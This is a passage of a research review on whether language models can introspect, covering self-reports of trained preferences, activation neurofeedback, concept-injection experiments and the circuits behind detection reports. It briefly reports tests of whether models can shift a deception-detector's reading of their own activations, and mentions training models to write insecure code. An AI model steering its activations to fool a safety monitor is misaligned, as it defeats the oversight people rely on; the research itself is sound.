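The training data contained 50 choices for each character but not the weights. Plunkett and colleagues estimated the weights the models had learned from another 50 choices per character. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The reports correlated with the learned weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos doesn't explain the result. The models also couldn't have inferred the weights from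 their own choices, because those choices weren't in the conversation.

Training on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest correlation found for people reporting the weights behind their own choices is about 0.80. For new characters, where the models had only their existing ideas about what each would want, the same training raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This second improvement is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because the models' ideas about what Jean Valjean, for example, looks for in a cereal come from common knowledge, and another model might guess the weights just as well.

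Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. They acknowledge that training a model to use certain weights might also have taught it to report them, without any "looking inward". As Singh and colleagues put it, the model may be retrieving a stored fact about its preferences. One way to test this would be to steer the model to ignore natural light in a single decision. If it retrieves a stored weight, it would still report that light matters to it, but if it monitors its decision as it makes it, it would report that light didn't matter this time.

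### Describing a trained disposition

Betley, Bao and colleagues came up with the idea of training a disposition into a model and then asking the model about it. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), they trained models on examples of risk-seeking behavior, risk-averse behavior or insecure code. The models could then describe what they had learned, with statements such as "The code I write is insecure". The examples contained no such descriptions for the models to repeat.

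Models could make these statements accurately without inspecting their dispositions. Plunkett and colleagues note that training a model to seek risk might also train it to call itself risk-seeking. Song, Mahowald and Hu suggest that the original training data might already have linked unsafe code with admissions of writing it.

Studies suggest that the mechanism can be very simple. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) produced accurate self-descriptions with a rank-1 adapter, about the smallest change that fine-tuning can make to a weight matrix. A single steering vector reproduced nearly all of the effect, but each kind of behavior needed its own vector. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites Wang and colleagues, who found that the ability sometimes persisted when training could adjust only a bias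 vector, which adds the same numbers whatever the input.

A constant vector can't monitor anything, although later layers could in principle detect it. A simpler possibility is that the vector represents something like "risk", which would make the model favor risky bets and also make it more likely to use words such as "bold" when describing itself. The disposition and the description would then have a common cause, but the vector wouldn't represent the model itself, just as a direction for French doesn't. If so, the vector should also make the model describe other people as bolder, unless something connects it specifically to "I".

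### Labeling one's own activations

In human neurofeedback, people watch a live signal computed from their own brain activity and learn to change it. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapts the technique to test whether models can report a signal computed from their own activations and whether they can control it.

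For the reporting task, the experimenters ran a model on sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" and measured how far its activations pointed in a chosen direction. They labeled each sentence by whether this measurement was high or low. The model then read a series of labeled sentences and had to label a new one. Models often succeeded, which looks like self-monitoring because the labels come from the model's own activations.

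But a label can come from activations and still be predictable from the text. For example, some of the directions came from a probe for whether an action was wrong, and anyone who read enough labeled examples could work out the pattern without seeing any activations. Singh and colleagues tested this explanation with two controls on Llama-3.1 models.

In one control experiment, researchers shuffled the right-and-wrong labels before training the probe. Training still produced a definite direction in the model's activations, but that direction no longer corresponded to a moral difference. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label.

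The other control concerned principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the token vectors that the model looks up before its first layer processes the text. These classifiers predicted the labels at least as well as the model did.

The classifiers' success is enough to undermine the claim of privileged access, because it shows that the task can be done without seeing the model's processing. The collapse in accuracy after shuffling is less decisive. Ji-An and colleagues think that models can monitor only a limited "metacognitive space" of directions, and compare this with human and animal neurofeedback, in which some signals are much easier to learn than others. A model that could read some of its activations might therefore still fail with an arbitrary direction.

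### How strongly a model believes in Paris

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to conflicts between a model's knowledge and its prompt. For example, the model learned in training that George Auriol worked in Paris, but the prompt might say he worked in London and then ask where he worked.

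To measure the strength of each answer, they took the model's activations at every layer and every step of its reply. They used Patchscopes to have the model describe each activation, and then counted how many of the descriptions mentioned the answer:

belief dominance of "Paris" = descriptions that mention "Paris" ÷ (steps × layers)

A 10-step reply from an 80-layer model has 800 activations. If the descriptions of 200 of them mention Paris, the belief dominance is 0.25. The experimenters sorted these values into three groups, showed the model 30 labeled examples, and asked it to predict the group for new ones.

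Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on only the token vectors of two names, such as "George Auriol" and "London", taken before any processing. The classifiers had no access to the rest of the prompt, so they couldn't detect the conflict in it. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Who predicts the group | Llama 3 70B, learned answer | Llama 3 70B, prompt's answer | Gemma 3 27B, learned answer | Gemma 3 27B, prompt's answer |
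|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 46% | 54% | 48% | 42% |
| Classifier given the subject and the prompt's answer | 50% | 55% | 57% | 50% |
| Classifier given both answers | 49% | 57% | 55% | 48% |

The classifiers learned from 450 examples and the models from 30, so the table doesn't show which learns better. It does show that the classifiers can match the models using only the names. Singh and colleagues suspect that much of this comes from how common the names are, since models have learned more about famous people and places.

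Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also ran an intervention whose result is harder to dismiss with this control. They inserted an activation representing the prompt's answer without changing the text, and the model's predictions shifted toward that answer, so the text alone can't explain the shift. But as Singh and colleagues point out, a model that bases its predictions on the two names would react in the same way, because the inserted activation changes its representation of those names. The experiment shows that the prediction depends on an internal state, which may represent London rather than the model's belief.

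### Moving a score without changing the sentence

The task of controlling activations has the same weakness as the task of reporting them. Ji-An and colleagues asked models to write a new sentence that would earn a particular label. If the label goes with kind actions, a model can succeed by writing about a kind action.

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues removed this option in *In-Context Neurofeedback* (September 2026). They told a model to output the same sentence on each of 50 turns and to maximize a score it received after each turn. A probe computed the score from the model's activations, but they didn't tell the model what the score measured. For example, the score might rise with positive sentiment in one condition and with negative sentiment in another. If the model can control its activations, the probe's readings should end up higher in the first condition than in the second.

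This design largely addresses Singh and colleagues' objection, because neither the sentence nor the instructions reveal the target. But across four models and three topics, only 45 of 120 comparisons showed a significant difference in the predicted direction, and all the effects were small. Nineteen of the 45 came from one model, Qwen3-8B.

Even some of these effects might not be control. If the probe rates a sentence's positivity at 70, the model sees "Score: 70" in one condition and "Score: 30" in the other. A conversation full of good scores is more cheerful than one full of bad scores, and this alone could make the model process the sentence more positively. This explanation would work less well for other topics, but 24 of the 45 significant results concerned sentiment.

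An October follow-up, *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026), avoids most of this problem. It used 42 scores, most with no obvious meaning, such as how sharply the activations change direction from word to word. The researchers asked models to raise a score in some sessions and lower it in others, and compared the results with sessions that used random scores.

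The experimenters first let the models write freely. Gemma-4-31B moved its own scores by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale, and Qwen3.5-27B by 11. But the effects were similar when each model wrote sentences to move another model's scores. The models were good at finding the kind of sentence that gets a good score, which doesn't require access to their own activations.

Baldelli and colleagues then had the models repeat a fixed sentence, so that they could change the score only by processing the same words differently. Seven of ten models showed no control. In the other three (Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B), scores differed by up to 2 points depending on whether the model was told to raise or lower them. The effect was small but consistent, and neither word choice nor random drift over a long conversation can explain it. No model learned to lower the score of a safety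 monitor, such as a deception detector, while repeating a sentence that the monitor would flag, though one model could raise it.

These three models provide the best evidence from neurofeedback that a model can influence its own activations without changing its text. But the experiment doesn't show that the models represent those activations. People can raise their heart rate by thinking about an argument without knowing what their heart rate is.

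## Planting a concept and asking the model whether it noticed

Neurofeedback results are hard to interpret because the text a model reads or writes usually contains clues to its activations. Concept injection removes those clues. The experimenter adds a known concept's vector to the model's activations and asks the model whether it notices anything. *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) compares the technique to neurosurgery. The question is worded the same with or without the vector, so a difference in the model's first words must come from the injection. It is much less clear whether the model has noticed the injection or merely reacted to it.

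### How the experiment works

To make a vector for "bread", Lindsey asked a model to "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activation at the last token before its reply. He then subtracted the average activation for the same request made with each of 100 other words. He used 50 such vectors in the main experiments, for words including "dust", "poetry" and "algorithms".

The recording captures the model just before it talks about bread, so the vector may encode a tendency to talk about bread as well as the concept of bread.

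Injecting a concept means steering the model with this vector. Lindsey multiplied the vector by a strength of 1, 2, 4 or 8 and added it to the residual stream at the layer where he had recorded it. He tried layers spread through each model.

In the prompt, the user claims to be an interpretability researcher who can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind and will do so on half of the trials. The model briefly acknowledges this. The user then announces Trial 1 and asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. The injection begins just before "Trial 1" and continues while the model answers.

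Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the answers. A trial counted as a success only if the tested model answered coherently, claimed to notice a thought, and named the right concept or something close to it. It also had to claim detection before or while first mentioning the concept. Steering makes models talk about the concept, so a model could otherwise infer from its own strange words that something was wrong. One trial counted as a failure because Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", and only then reported an injected thought about amphitheaters.

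### About one trial in five

Lindsey tested nine released Claude models. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Each setting had 50 trials, so that is only about ten successes, and the figure is probably slightly too high because it comes from the best of many settings. In Opus 4.1, the best layer was about two-thirds of the way through the model. None of the nine models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection.

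The model usually did not report weak injections, and strong ones overwhelmed it. With a strong "vegetables" vector, it answered "fruits and vegetables are good for me". At intermediate strengths, a concept could affect the answer without the model reporting it. With "ocean", the model said it detected no injected thought and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".

Successful answers often included vivid details, such as a thought feeling "overly intense". Lindsey treats only the detection and the concept's name as verified, because the experiment cannot check the rest.

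The result also depended on the prompt. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%. But only 2 of the 50 answers suggested that the model was aware of the planted concept.

A tendency to talk about bread could explain some successes, because answering "yes" gives the model a chance to mention it. Lindsey therefore tried a prompt that invited the model to name any concept it liked if it detected nothing. Answering "no" then gave it the same chance, but the model still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

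### Text, intentions and aquariums

An injected vector might make a model misread its input, as if the input contained the word "bread". To test this, Lindsey showed models a sentence such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly" and injected a vector for an unrelated concept over the sentence's tokens. In separate trials, he asked the models to repeat the sentence or to say what word they thought about while reading it.

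Only an exact copy of the sentence counted as correct. For the other question, a judge matched the model's word to one of ten candidates, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. All the models answered both questions correctly far more often than chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 again did best. A model can therefore keep a planted concept separate from the text. Lindsey doesn't find this very surprising, since some attention heads could retrieve the text and others the concept. The task is also easier than detection, because planting a concept such as "bread" already makes the model more likely to say the word, which is the correct answer.

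The next experiment used prefilling, which means writing part of a model's reply for it. Lindsey again asked what word came to mind, but he filled in an irrelevant answer, such as "bread", and then asked whether the model had meant to say that. Models usually called it an accident. They did so less often when he injected the bread vector at the sentence before the prefilled word, and they sometimes invented a reason for having thought of bread. This reduction was largest in Opus 4 and 4.1. Injecting the vector after the prefilled word had no similar effect.

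Lindsey concludes that the models check the word against their earlier intentions, which the injection has altered. The models evidently use earlier activations rather than only rereading the text. But the injection might instead have changed what the models associated with the sentence, making "bread" seem a reasonable answer. Lindsey checked that the models could still copy the sentence, but a model could copy it perfectly and still associate it with bread.

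In Opus 4.1, this experiment worked best with injections slightly over halfway through the model. Injecting at the layer that was best for detection had no effect here, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

The last experiment tested whether models could control their internal representations. Lindsey told them to write an unrelated sentence while thinking about a concept, such as aquariums, and measured how closely their activations aligned with that concept's vector. All the models represented the concept more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Most represented it more strongly than unrelated concepts even when told not to think about it.

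A promised reward for thinking about aquariums worked about as well as an instruction. A passing remark such as "I often think about aquariums" had much less effect, so the word's presence in the prompt doesn't fully explain the result. The concept faded by the final layer in Opus 4.1 but was still present there in the Claude 3 models. Lindsey acknowledges that this control may not require introspective awareness. A model has to prepare concepts when someone asks it to write about them, and the same mechanism might respond to "think about".

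### A general push towards "yes"

Most of the dispute concerns the detection experiment. The simplest rival explanation is that injection makes the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey tested this with 20 questions whose answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater or whether the model gets tired. At the strength used for detection, injection did not increase "yes" answers to these questions.

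However, the same push toward "yes" can change the answer to one question and not another. Suppose the model scores "no" 3 points above "yes" when asked about injected thoughts, and 10 points above when asked about breathing underwater. An injection that adds 4 points to "yes" will flip only the first answer. Counting answers would then suggest a specific ability to detect injections, although the injection raised the score for "yes" equally on both questions.

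*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by directly comparing the scores Llama 3.1 8B gave to "yes" and "no". Without an injection, "no" led by 3.96 on the detection question. The strongest injection at the first layer moved the score towards "yes" by 3.19 on that question and by 3.22 on factual questions whose answer is no. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.999.

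If we call any shift towards "yes" a detection, the model is 97.3% accurate at that setting. But "no" is still ahead by 0.77 after the average shift, and the same shift makes the model more likely to agree that humans can breathe underwater. For this model, the push towards "yes" explains the whole effect. *Introspection or entropy?* uses a similar comparison to argue that current open models don't meet Lindsey's requirements for an internal route and a representation of the model's own state.

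Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the detection experiment with two larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts. They found little sign that injection pushed the models towards answering "yes" to plain factual questions, so they wrote controls that more closely resembled the detection prompt. In separate controls, they asked whether *another* model had received an injected thought, whether the researcher had given the model being tested the feeling of having hands, and whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

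At many layers, the models said "yes" about another model as often as about themselves. An injection into one model provides no evidence about a different one, so these answers suggest a bias towards "yes" that is specific to this kind of prompt. At other layers, the models said "yes" more often about themselves. But even at one of these layers, with a strong injection, Qwen claimed to feel that it had hands 29% of the time and agreed about the cow in 16.3% of coherent answers. It claimed to detect a thought more often than either, so the bias doesn't seem to explain all of its claims of detection. Still, the controls show how much of an apparently clear "yes" can come from the wording of the question.

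In *Latent Introspection*, Kulveit (2026) planted concepts in an earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which normally denied any injection. When the prompt included accurate information about how models might introspect, the model's sensitivity to injection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. This is further evidence that such prompts don't simply make a model say "yes" to everything.

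The low rate of false alarms can't rule out that the injection itself pushes the model toward answering "yes", since trials without an injection lack that push. Kulveit therefore also measured how well the model's responses identified which of nine concepts was injected. The responses carried 1.05 bits of information about the concept, up from 0.61 without the added explanation. Perfect identification would carry about 3.17 bits, while noise or a preference for "yes" alone would carry none. But Lederman and Mahowald caution that steering makes the model more likely to say the planted word whether or not it recognizes the concept as planted.

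### Sensing where and how much

Hahami and colleagues looked for a subtler ability in the same Llama 8B model that had failed the "yes" test. They had it choose between sentence 1 and sentence 2, because a push towards "yes" can't help a model make that choice.

In one task, researchers injected a concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked the model which injection was stronger. They then swapped the strengths so that a preference for either sentence would cancel out. The model chose correctly up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In another task, they injected a concept into one of ten sentences, cycling through all ten positions, and asked the model which sentence it was. Accuracy reached 88%, compared with 10% for guessing.

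These results show that the "yes" explanation doesn't fully account for the answers, even when the model is small. The answers depend on differences between internal states that the text doesn't reveal. Hahami and colleagues call this partial introspection.

The model might be choosing correctly just by comparing the lengths of activations, since stronger injections will often make them longer. This would be much like the alarm that responds to an activation's length. Both abilities also depended on injections near the start of the network. The 88% came from layer 2, and accuracy at finding the sentence fell to chance beyond layer 8. A vector added so early is close to a change in the input, so finding it may be much like finding a garbled sentence on a page.

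A mechanism that responds only to a vector's length fits Lindsey's results in Opus 4.1 less well. The model reported no random vectors until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and at that length it reported only 9 of 100. With concept vectors at strength 2, it detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. The direction of the injected vector must therefore matter as well as its length.

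Subtracting a concept vector at strength 4 worked about as well as adding one, even though the negative of a concept such as "bread" has no obvious meaning. The concepts the model named in these trials had no clear pattern. The mechanism may respond to unusual activity along certain directions without identifying what that activity represents.

### Something unusual, probably an apple

Lindsey's scoring rule requires a model to detect a thought and name it, but detection and naming might have separate causes. A model could detect that something was unusual and then name "bread" only because the injection was steering it to talk about bread. Lederman and Mahowald call such detection content-agnostic, and they tested for it by studying wrong answers.

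Averaged over strengths, Qwen claimed to detect a thought in up to 53.9% of trials and Llama in up to 31.7%, depending on the layer. Neither model gave a false alarm in the control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). They named the right concept much less often, in at most 13.9% of trials for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama.

These figures can't be compared directly with Lindsey's 20%, because Lederman and Mahowald left out garbled, off-topic and hallucinated answers, while Lindsey counted incoherent answers as failures. Lederman and Mahowald also sometimes kept settings where only a small share of the answers was usable. The difference in scoring may partly explain why *emergent introspection does not replicate on llama 3 1 405b* reports a failure with the same Llama model under Lindsey's strict rule, which requires the model to both detect the concept and name it correctly.

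When Qwen named a wrong concept, it chose "apple" in 3,542 of 4,733 cases (74.8%). "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. If the models had partly detected the planted concepts, their wrong guesses should have leaned towards related words, but they did not. The guesses tended to be ordinary, concrete and pleasant words, and this remained true for Qwen after Lederman and Mahowald excluded "apple".

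Qwen's choice of "apple" partly reflects a general tendency to produce that word. When asked to "Name a word", it gives "apple" a probability of 97%. But "apple" was not a likely response to the detection prompt without an injection, so the prompt alone can't explain the guesses. Lederman and Mahowald leave the cause of the preference open.

They also tried to separate detection from naming by experiment. In the original prompt, the model acknowledges the instructions with "Ok." They replaced this with the planted concept, so the model appeared to have said "Bread." for no reason. Across layers, the largest increases for Qwen were 17.7 percentage points in correct naming and 11.4 in detection. For Llama, they were 9.3 and 7.8 points. Naming improved more than detection at every layer.

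Seeing "Bread." in the conversation helped the models name the concept, but they still never claimed an injection when there was none. Lederman and Mahowald also stopped the steering before the model began to answer. The models then named the concept correctly much less often, which suggests that naming it depends largely on continued steering during the answer.

People may do something similar. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often explain their behavior by finding a plausible cause, not by observing the real one. Lederman and Mahowald compare this with a model that correctly detects an anomaly and then invents its content, though they still call the detection introspection.

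If this is right, the two parts of "I notice an unusual thought about bread" have separate origins in these models. An anomaly signal produces "unusual", and steering produces "bread". If the model says "apple" instead, that word comes from a default guess. Even when every word of such a report is true, it provides no evidence of a self-description with parts.

It is harder to say how far this applies to Opus. Lindsey thinks naming the concept after detecting it needs no special explanation, because steering makes models talk about the concept anyway. But Opus 4.1 detected and named abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" more successfully than the other kinds of words he tried, though a signal that doesn't depend on meaning could still be stronger for some directions than for others.

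### An obsession written in the prompt

In Lindsey's design, the model's state is unusual on exactly the trials where someone altered its activations, so a model that recognizes only the unusual state can get a perfect score. To distinguish this from recognizing the alteration itself, Singh and colleagues added a condition in which the state should be unusual even though nobody has altered the activations.

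They began the prompt with a long series of statements such as "You are obsessed with sushi" and "Everything revolves around sushi", then gave the usual explanation of injected thoughts. They used 32 concepts and compared three kinds of trial: no intervention, an injected vector, and the obsession prompt.

They first gave models the same two options as in Lindsey's experiment, an injected thought or none. The table shows how often three of the five models reported an injected thought:

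| Model | No intervention | Injected vector | Obsession prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

Gemma reported some injections and raised no false alarms, but it reported an injection more than four times as often when the concept was merely in the prompt (last column) as when it was injected. Qwen2.5 detected no injections. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern more clearly, detecting a substantial share of injections with few false alarms, but they also often labeled obsession prompts as injections.

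These mistakes are partly understandable. Singh and colleagues told the model that it couldn't stop thinking about sushi, then asked whether someone had put a thought into its mind, so "yes" may have seemed the closer of two imperfect answers. They therefore repeated the test with three options: an injected thought, a manipulated prompt, or neither. They also told the models that each would occur on a third of the trials.

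Llama 3.1 70B answered one version of this test as follows:

| What the experimenters did | Reported an injection | Reported a manipulated prompt | Reported neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.7% | 22.3% | 66.1% |
| Injected a vector | 40.2% | 37.6% | 21.5% |
| Added the obsession prompt | 17.3% | 27.7% | 55.0% |

When the experimenters injected a vector, the model usually reported that something had happened, but it attributed this to the prompt almost as often as to an injection. With another wording, it performed near chance and reported injections too often. The other models also failed the three-way test, some because they favored one answer regardless of what the experimenters had done. Singh and colleagues conclude that success on a two-option test can come from a general sensitivity to irregularity, and doesn't show that models specifically detect interventions on their activations.

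A general alarm doesn't fully explain the results either. Llama 70B reported an injection more than twice as often for real injections as for obsession prompts, so it had some information about the difference. It also missed more than half of the obsession prompts, although they were written out at the start of its input. Some of the errors might have occurred because the model misunderstood the task or failed to connect the task's options with the evidence.

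The choice of layer also makes the test hard. Singh and colleagues used the layer and strength at which each model detected injections most accurately. For Llama 70B, that was layer 2, near the start of the network. An injection that early may be hard for the model to distinguish from a change in its input, because most of the network processes both in much the same way. Lindsey's best layer in Opus 4.1 was about two-thirds of the way through, where the two might differ more.

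Singh and colleagues caution that representing a state is different from knowing where it came from. Someone with a tune in their head can be aware of it without knowing whether they heard it in a shop or thought of it themselves. Similarly, a model might represent "I am now thinking about sushi" without representing whether a prompt or a vector caused the thought. Such a model would fail the test despite having a second-order representation.

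A model could also pass the three-way test without a second-order representation if injections left a trace that prompts never produce, such as an unusual length, and a simple mechanism detected it. The test can therefore show what a report responds to, but determining whether a second-order representation produced the report would also require evidence about the mechanism behind it.

### Trained denials and closed models

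In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reviewed a year of this research in December. He reproduced the existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested explanations that don't involve introspection. He found the results "fairly messy". Definitive conclusions are not yet possible, but he thinks other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection and generally weaken the case for it.

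Many chat models deny having mental states because of how they represent themselves as AIs, a complication Lindsey examined. When asked about injected thoughts, a model might therefore register an injection and still answer that it has no thoughts to detect. Lindsey noticed that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in his experiments, and that versions trained to avoid refusals did better. A low detection rate can therefore underestimate a model's ability to detect injections.

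The same habit can make detection look better than it is. A model that routinely denies having thoughts will raise no false alarms, whether or not it can inspect itself. If injections sometimes disrupt the habit, the model will answer "yes" only on injection trials, which would look like detection even if the model noticed nothing.

Lindsey's comparisons are compatible with this explanation. The base models he tried, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants, had fairly high false-alarm rates, and none of them detected and named injected concepts more often than it raised false alarms. Some versions trained to avoid refusals also raised many false alarms. Later training therefore seems to matter for whether models answer differently on trials with and without an injection. It could do this by developing an ability to introspect, or by teaching models to deny noticing an injected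 concept, a denial that injections can disrupt.

Half of Lindsey's control questions were about the model itself, including whether it was human or had a physical form. If injection broke down denials in general, Opus 4.1 should have started saying "yes" to some of these, but it didn't. This is evidence against that explanation for Opus, though a model may deny being human much more firmly than it denies having an injected thought. Injection can disrupt such denials in Qwen, which claimed to feel its hands.

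Outside researchers can't resolve the question for Claude, because injecting a vector requires access to the model's activations and Anthropic doesn't provide it. Singh and colleagues had to use open models for this reason, and Shiller thinks the most plausible candidates for introspection are models that only their developers can test directly. He finds other explanations for much of the effect in open models that show similar results. This doesn't prove that those explanations also apply to Opus, but he argues that it shifts the burden of proof to researchers with access, who would need to show that their models are different. They could start by giving Opus the three-way test with injections at the layer where it detects them best. They could also compare its scores for "yes" on the detection question with those on Lederman and Mahowald's questions about hands, cows and other models.

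## Circuits behind reports of planted concepts

A model might say "I detect an injected thought" because it has become more likely to answer "yes" to any question, because some mechanism in it responds to unusual activations, or because it represents its own state. The sentence would be the same in each case. Behavioral tests can rule out some explanations, and with an open-weights model researchers can also trace the signal from the injection to the answer.

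Uzay Macar, Li Yang and colleagues studied reports of planted concepts in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, mainly with the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. They used Lindsey's prompt and injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62. On average, Gemma claimed to detect a thought in 38% of these trials, but it always did so for "garlic" and never for "silk" or "irony". It raised no false alarms when the prompt announced a trial number from 1 to 10, but announcing "Trial 30" reliably made it report a thought about apples.

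### How an injection turns off "no"

The simplest mechanism would be a single direction that favors "yes", with some concept vectors containing more of it than others. To test this, Macar and colleagues found the direction that separates concepts Gemma often detects from those it rarely detects. When they reduced this component in the often-detected vectors to its level in the rarely detected ones, detection fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. When they kept this component and swapped everything else, detection fell to 44.4%, so the direction explains only part of the effect.

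Gemma also sometimes detected both a vector and its exact opposite, which a single direction couldn't make it do. This happened for 23.3% of pairs of often-detected concepts when the vector was one concept's vector minus the other's.

To find the components responsible, they replaced the output of each attention or MLP layer with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing attention outputs made little difference. Replacing the MLP output at layer 45 had the largest effect, reducing detection from 39.0% to 24.2%.

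They then used transcoders, networks trained to imitate an MLP layer with many features, few of which are active at once. These suggested a chain with three steps:

1. The injection activates "evidence carriers", mostly in the layers just after it. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and each becomes more active as the injection gets stronger. Some are specific to a concept, such as geology features for "granite", while others respond to interjections and informal transitions.
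2. The carriers suppress "gates", features in layers 45 to 61 that favor the answer "no". In ordinary text, the most important gate is active around phrases such as "can't say no".
3. With the gates suppressed, "no" is no longer the default answer, and the model can report a thought.

The experimenters tested the chain by resetting features to the values they have without an injection and by copying their values from injected runs into normal ones. They also wrote "Yes, I detect an injected thought" for Gemma and measured how often it then named the right concept.

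| Intervention | Claims of detection | Correct naming after a prewritten "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Reset 200 gates | 39.5% → 10.1% | 57.7% → 46.2% |
| Reset 441,000 carriers | 38.6% → 13.8% | 57.7% → 38.3% |
| Copy gate values into a normal run | 0% → at most 25.1% | not tested |
| Copy carrier values into a normal run | 0% → about 10.5% | not tested |

Resetting the carriers also roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate, as the proposed chain predicts. Resetting the 200 features that most favor "yes" had no measurable effect. Gemma's "yes" therefore depends more on removing a "no" than on adding support for "yes".

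The gates' activation falls whether the experimenters add a concept vector or subtract it. A similar mechanism in Opus 4.1 would explain why subtracting concept vectors worked about as well as adding them, although nobody outside Anthropic can check whether the model has one.

### Separate parts for "whether" and "what"

Resetting the gates removed about three quarters of Gemma's detections but only a fifth of its correct namings. Detection also worked best with injections in the middle of the network, while naming worked best with injections near the end. The two abilities are therefore partly separate, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding that models can detect an injection and then wrongly guess "apple".

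Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, found a similar division between reporting that a concept is present and reporting where it is. They injected a concept at one of ten tokens, or at none, and asked three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters for the token's label or "none". In each model, 32 attention heads in the middle layers affected whether the model reported a position, and one or two "router" heads in a later layer helped select which one.

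To separate the two roles, Zou and colleagues recorded the middle-layer heads' outputs in a run with an injection at one token, and the routers' outputs in a run with an injection at a different token. They then patched both sets of outputs into a run without an injection. The models named the routers' token in 38–40% of trials and the middle-layer heads' token in only 3–5%. When the middle-layer heads had their normal values, the models mostly answered "none", even if the routers' outputs carried a location.

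In Gemma 27B, by contrast, no individual attention head seemed to matter. The difference probably comes from the tasks. Zou and colleagues altered a single earlier token, so attention had to carry the signal to the answer, whereas in Lindsey's procedure the injection is also present where the model answers. Lindsey thinks the most mundane explanation of his results is a collection of narrow circuits, some of which may reuse machinery unrelated to introspection.

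### What later training adds

The base version of Gemma reported detecting a thought in 42.3% of trials without an injection and about as often with one. Its gates also responded much more weakly to injections.

To find out which training stage matters, Macar and colleagues tested OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers publish a copy of the model after each stage. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good answers, the model still produced many false alarms. These almost disappeared after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other.

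They then varied this training themselves, starting from the fine-tuned model:

| Further training | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Preferred answers only | −13.5 points |
| Preference pairs (DPO) | +14.4 points |
| Pairs with the preference assigned at random | +0.6 points |
| Pairs with every preference reversed | −21.8 points |

Training only on mathematics pairs gave a difference of +7.8 points, so the pairs did not have to be about introspection. Macar and colleagues did not establish why comparing answers has this effect.

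Later training can also hide a model's ability to detect planted concepts. Models learn to refuse harmful requests, and a single direction in their activations largely controls this refusal. Removing that direction from Gemma raised detection of weaker injections from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The gates still worked, so they are not simply part of the refusal mechanism.

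A constant vector trained to improve these reports raised detection by 74.7 percentage points on new concepts, with no false alarms. But it made Gemma worse at other kinds of self-report. Gemma identified 16.1% of the replies that someone else had written for it, down from 36.3%. On one set of multiple-choice questions, it acknowledged 21.5% of the hints that had changed its answer, down from 37.5%. The vector seems to make Gemma more assertive when asked about injections, without improving its self-knowledge in general.

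Models can report some injections without any of this later training. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, asked the base version of OLMo 3 32B which of nine sentences they had altered with an injection. With a strong injection at the first layer, the model was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. With an injection six layers later, it was right 37.7% of the time.

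A linear probe can easily find the information needed to locate the altered sentence. Even in a network with random weights, the probe identified the sentence 37.2% of the time, because attention carries traces of the injection to later positions. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were still at chance. Learning to report the location may only require learning to use a trace that is already there, though Rubin and colleagues didn't establish that the model uses the same information as the probe.

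### A signal that fades before the answer

In the study of latent introspection, Kulveit and his coauthors steered a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation and stored the attention keys and values. Transformers store these so that they don't have to compute them again. The researchers then removed the steering and asked the model about the injection. The words of the conversation were the same with or without an injection, so any difference in the answer had to come from the stored keys and values.

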